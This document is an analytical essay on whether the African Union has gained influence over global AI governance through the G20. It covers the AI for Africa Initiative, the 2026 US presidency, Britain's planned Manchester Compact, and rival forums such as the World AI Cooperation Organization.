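As of early December 2026, a year after the summit, there appears to be no public record of a project, budget or list of participants under the AI for Africa Initiative itself. Related activity is easier to find, but most of it is run by others.

The largest sum came from the United Arab Emirates, a guest at the Johannesburg summit. It announced $1 billion there for AI infrastructure and services in Africa, according to Startup Scene's *$1B African AI Infrastructure Expansion Unveiled by UAE at G20 Summit*. *UAE Commits $1 Billion to Transform Africa’s AI Infrastructure at G20 Summit* (Amonimo, 2025) calls the programme the "AI for Development Initiative", so it is separate from the platform that the G20 and the AU share. The two reports disagree about whether a minister or the crown prince of Abu Dhabi made the announcement. The summit may have prompted the pledge,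 or it may only have been where the pledge was announced.

The B20, the G20's business forum, planned a $100 million fund for start-ups. After the summit, the organisers still had to decide how to govern the fund and find its main investors before anyone could apply, according to WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund*. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched another scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026. Their officials met in Abidjan in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

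Of the pledges made in Cape Town, UNESCO's promise to train 15,000 civil servants most closely matches later activity. UNESCO and the University of Oxford offer civil servants a free twelve-hour online course on AI and digital government, according to AI for Good, a UN platform. In Kenya, UNESCO and the national school of government want to reach 20,000 officials with the course by 2027, according to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN financing body. That would exceed the number pledged, but neither organisation connects the course to the pledge, and the 20,000 is still only a target.

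### A first link or a free gesture

Supporters see the initiative as the first institutional link between the G20 and the AU on AI. The South Centre credited the AU with developing it and thought it would reinforce the Continental AI Strategy. TechCabal, a Nigerian technology site, judged in *Africa at the centre* that the declaration was starting to move beyond talk of inclusion. AU officials who ask governments or development banks for computing power can now cite a text adopted by the leaders of China, Japan and the large European economies. A later presidency can also revive a named platform more easily than it can start one. The initiative may have been included only because it was voluntary, since a compulsory fund would have needed the consent of the governments that had to pay into it.

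A sceptical reading is that the leaders agreed because the text required nothing new of them. A member can honour it by doing nothing or by relabelling an existing project. TechCabal asked who would run the initiative and whether it would attract "real money". John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, told the site that "the G20 signals intent" and that Africa's own laws and oversight would decide whether the continent keeps the value of its data. The Wilson Center had advised South Africa and the AU to avoid lengthy aspirations and concentrate on a few practical results, but the declaration has 122 paragraphs, four of them in its section on AI.

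The sceptics' case is stronger so far. A phrase that officials can cite has some value, but an institution needs people to run it, and the same presidency provided them in the Finance Track. *G20 Africa Engagement Framework (AEF) & AU G20 Continental Steering Mechanism* (Ndzana Olomo, 2026) sets out a five-year framework for the G20's financial work with Africa. It covers debt, infrastructure and the cost of borrowing, and AI is not one of its five pillars. This framework depends on goodwill too, because each presidency chooses which parts to pursue. But it has two dedicated posts at South Africa's treasury, a yearly consultation with the AU, annual reports to G20 ministers, a review in 2028 and a final report in 2030.

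## Has membership given the African Union influence over AI rules?

The AU faced harder conditions in the G20 in 2026 than in 2025, because it lost the host that had worked on its behalf. The United States took over the presidency in December 2025 and excluded South Africa from the year's meetings, which left the AU as the only African member taking part. South Africa had chaired about 130 official meetings, 25 of them ministerial, while the US programme has only four ministerial meetings before the leaders' summit, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa’s G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026). The United States also narrowed the agenda, keeping growth, energy, trade and innovation but dropping almost all of South Africa's development plans. By July, sources were describing the Miami summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Donald Trump and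 Xi Jinping, Patrick reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026).

Paul-Simon Handy, the institute's regional director in Addis Ababa, says South Africa still helps the AU frame its contributions and organise its own G20 meetings. But the AU has to negotiate on its own.

### The case the AU made in 2026

In April, the AU held a retreat in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, to align African positions and prepare a roadmap for the year. Willy Nyamitwe, a Burundian diplomat and the AU's deputy sherpa, told the meeting that membership would be measured by "tangible impact", not just presence. According to *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States’ G20 Presidency* (Alfaro-Pelico, 2026), participants concluded that the AU has positions but lacks the technical staff to defend them line by line in parallel working groups.

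The G20 is discussing AI this year in its Innovation Working Group, where the AU has tried to move the debate from speeding up the technology to "absorption capacity", Alfaro-Pelico's term for a country's ability to put AI to use. The argument is that an African clinic or farm needs steady electricity, affordable internet, local data and systems tested in local languages before the quality of the best models matters to it. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are offline, and sub-Saharan Africa spends about 0.38% of its GDP on research and development.

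The AU asks for flexible intellectual property rules and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also wants technical standards that smaller firms can meet. It worries that standards fixed before developing economies enter digital supply chains would lock them out.

The figures support the point about absorption, but neither measures how standards affect small firms. Early standards can even help latecomers by letting them build to one specification instead of several. The AU's worry is more convincing as a point about timing. If governments and large companies settle the standards while the AU is still short of specialists, African firms will have to meet requirements that nobody from the continent helped to write.

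These requests cost less than what the AU sought in 2025 because none obliges another government to pay for computing power. The United States, as G20 host, can also easily accept sandboxes and a slower approach to standards, since they fit its opposition to new institutions. On 1 September, a White House official said that the country would urge G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). But this position conflicts with the AU's older demand for a say in global decisions, because African states can't gain seats in institutions that don't exist. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

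G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). As of 5 December, there is therefore no leaders' declaration from the summit by which to judge the AU's work on AI.

### Silence, or patience

The Institute for Security Studies sees little sign of resistance from the AU in the meantime. Priyal Singh, a consultant there, says the Malabo retreat produced a roadmap. The AU issued a press release that month, *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa’s 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026), but does not seem to have published the roadmap, so outsiders can't compare the AU's aims with what it achieves.

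The institute's main evidence is a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors in Asheville, North Carolina. China did not support four paragraphs of the outcome document, so the United States had to issue it as a chair's statement. The AU agreed to the whole text, including a passage that welcomed the "successful streamlining" of the finance agenda. The institute suggests this amounted to welcoming the removal of South Africa's programme.

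This is weaker evidence on AI than on finance because the statement came from the Finance Track. Every other participant except China also accepted it, and the AU may have agreed with parts of it, such as the call for creditors to share losses fairly. Alfaro-Pelico also describes an intensive effort by several AU departments in both tracks. The two accounts are compatible because Alfaro-Pelico reports what the AU argued in meetings, while the institute looks for the results.

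In the AU's defence, the institute also says that the AU and other development-minded members may be choosing to sit out the US presidency, as South Africa has to, so they can save their effort for Britain's presidency in 2027. That would be a sensible use of staff, since the AU has few specialists and the host is unsympathetic. But the AU has not publicly said it is doing this, and its activity in the working groups doesn't look like sitting out. The institute warns that a year of silence could become the baseline for what Africa can expect from the G20.

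### What Britain plans for 2027

Britain will put AI at the centre of its presidency, but its concerns differ from the AU's. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. He also warned that AI systems able to improve themselves had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office also lists beneficial use among the compact's subjects. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home.

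G20 leaders are to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Britain hopes to mediate between the United States and China, but Burnham has admitted that it will not be easy to find rules acceptable to both, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026). The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarises a Politico report that also lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as obstacles.

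The AU does not appear to have responded publicly yet, though less than a week has passed. It could build on its Continental AI Strategy, which recommends that the Commission lead Africa's part in debates on existential risks, and on its Peace and Security Council's endorsement of "meaningful human control" in April. It could support the compact and ask in return that the safety checks cover African languages, or that African institutions carry out some of them. The second request is plausible because Britain already funds an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town. Compute and finance would be harder to fit in, except perhaps under beneficial use. If the AU has been waiting for a friendlier host, it may see progress on debt sooner than on AI.

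### Why influence is hard to come by

The AU lost a sympathetic chair when the G20 presidency changed between the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 and the Asheville meeting less than a year later. Commentators usually attribute the AU's weak influence to conditions in Africa, such as too few specialists, uneven national policies and dependence on foreign technology and money. These problems are real, but they changed little between the two meetings, so they better explain why the AU could not make up for losing the chair than why its influence declined.

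Of the three, the shortage of specialists is the easiest to fix. Alfaro-Pelico wants the AU to make its G20 Coordination Unit permanent, with staff on loan from member states' finance ministries, because otherwise "every presidency will open with the same scramble". African embassies in Washington should also take AU positions to the US sherpa's staff, since positions agreed in Addis Ababa have little effect if nobody delivers them. Neither step needs the consent of another G20 member.

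The AU has also sought help with training from Google, whose products African governments may need to regulate. Their partnership, which began in early 2026, centres on an AI skills programme for public officials. TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* raises the question of whether states are learning to govern foreign systems or to develop their own. Officials who can use an AI tool would still need to learn much more before they could negotiate a technical standard.

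Those negotiators come from countries with uneven national AI policies. Only six African countries had a national AI strategy when the AU adopted its own in July 2024. Others have been drafting theirs since, but no reliable current total has been found. The differences between countries may matter more than the total. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, describes several approaches. Egypt steers AI through a central council, and Morocco keeps its data law close to European norms. South Africa has strong data protection but is moving slowly on AI legislation, while Uganda, Kenya and Malawi stress control over their own data. More national strategies might make a common position harder to reach, because each government would have its own strategy to defend.

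Sidney doubts that quality is the problem and warns of "governance without power". Rules bind foreign companies when a government controls something they need, such as a large market, public contracts or infrastructure, and can inspect and punish them. Sidney therefore recommends that African governments write shared requirements into their public contracts. The AU could convene talks on those requirements, though the governments would sign the contracts. This is probably the most practical proposal, since it does not depend on the G20.

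At present, outside powers influence Africa's digital regulation more than the African Union influences global AI rules. Pollicy (2025), an African civil society group, identifies the EU as the main outside influence on the continent's digital regulation, ahead of the United States and China. According to iAfrica's (2026) summary of a May 2026 report by the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi and France's development agency, Africa's capacity to regulate has grown considerably but has not given it meaningful influence over global AI rules. The report proposes a $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa and a regulatory dialogue between the AU and the EU.

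According to Munga's *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026), Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the compute they need. The $60 billion Africa AI Fund, announced in Kigali in 2025, has not got under way. This dependence weakens any threat to turn a supplier away. It matters less at the UN, where a state with no data centres has the same vote as the United States, so it cannot explain why African states went to the Geneva dialogue in July 2026 without a finished common position.

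The AU could address part of that problem itself. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026) notes that the AU has a poor record of carrying out its summit decisions. It recommends that member states report on what they have done about AI and that the AU monitor them. Governments that guard their sovereignty would resist enforcement, but a reporting duty would be much less demanding.

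### Too many tables

The number of forums makes the staff shortage worse. On 2 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union launched another, the AI for Good Global Commission, with 40 members from governments, companies and international organisations. Munga notes that it met in Geneva that month alongside the UN's Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and a long-running UN forum on the information society, and that their agendas overlapped closely.

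Africa has more policymakers on the new commission than any other region. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs it, and its members include the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Munga sees a chance for these policymakers to coordinate, but also notes that an earlier commission on broadband issued more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years and still missed several of its main targets.

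Two weeks later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed this intergovernmental body in 2025, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The organization will be based in Shanghai and will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

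Ten of WAICO's 29 founding signatories are African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). One is Ethiopia, which hosts the AU's headquarters and whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is the AU's champion for AI. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that the country's technology ministry presented membership as a sign of its commitment to AI and international cooperation. The other nine are harder to identify. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed on 31 July, bringing the African total to at least 13, nearly a quarter of the AU's members.

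These governments were free to join, and they may benefit, because a rival offer from China can improve the terms they get from Europe or the United States. The drawback for the AU is that its members will help write AI policy in Shanghai before they have agreed on a common position.

### Would coordinating earlier help?

Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, is more hopeful about what the AU can do without large markets or data centres. The essay responds to Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires*, which describes the United States, China and the EU as the three centres of digital power. Spiniello accepts that commercial dependence spreads their rules abroad, but objects that Bradford's account makes everyone else look like mere recipients. Spiniello argues that the AU can shape norms, meaning shared ideas of what good governance requires, if its members state common priorities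 and coordinate their positions before negotiations reach their final stages. The essay offers the Continental AI Strategy as an example of how they might do this.

The AU's record at the UN fits the argument, though mostly as an example of late coordination. The AU's Executive Council endorsed the African Digital Compact only about nine weeks before world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact. In Geneva, there was no finished position to coordinate around.

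South Africa's G20 presidency is the best evidence for Spiniello's argument. The AU had adopted its Strategy more than four months before the presidency began, so officials in Pretoria could design the AI for Africa Initiative around a finished text. But the presidency also shows the limits of adopting a text early, because the G20 leaders left the Strategy out of their paragraphs on AI even though the host was already sympathetic.

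In 2026, the AU met in Malabo eight months before the G20 summit, but the United States had already chosen the themes for its presidency and removed most of the subjects on which the AU had a prepared position. To coordinate early enough, the AU has to agree on its positions before the next presidency sets its agenda, which leaves it very little time to prepare for the Manchester summit.

### Telling influence from agreement

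Matanda (2025), in *Symbolism to Transformation*, judges the AU's first summit as a G20 member, in Rio de Janeiro in 2024, a success overall, partly because the summit documents reflected AU priorities such as financial reform and climate resilience. But Brazil and other members wanted these things too, so the documents don't show whether the AU got them included. Albert Muchanga, then the AU's sherpa, said more cautiously that membership was more than symbolic but that the AU had not reshaped the global economic agenda.

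The AU's influence on the Miami declaration will be just as hard to judge. A warning against premature standards would match what the AU asked for, but the United States, as host, wants less regulation anyway. A general call for fairness would be no better as evidence, since Xi Jinping has also called for "just, equitable" AI governance in an article for the summit. A commitment to test AI systems in African languages would be better evidence, especially if it was missing from the US draft and the AU had asked for it in writing. The evidence would be stronger still if another member had objected to the commitment and then given way.

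G20 negotiators rarely publish their drafts, so the AU would have to supply much of this evidence. It could release the Malabo roadmap and its written proposals after the summit, when publishing them can no longer weaken its bargaining position. Diplomats from other delegations could then confirm or dispute its account.

Even wording that the AU demonstrably won may change nothing outside the text. Evidence of a practical effect would be a standards body easing a requirement for small firms, or a government paying for computing time it had not already planned to offer. Researchers can also ask the intended beneficiaries. In 2016, the G20 launched an initiative to support industrialisation in Africa. Three years later, the UN's industrial development agency surveyed the initiative's intended beneficiaries, who, according to Matanda, did not know it existed.
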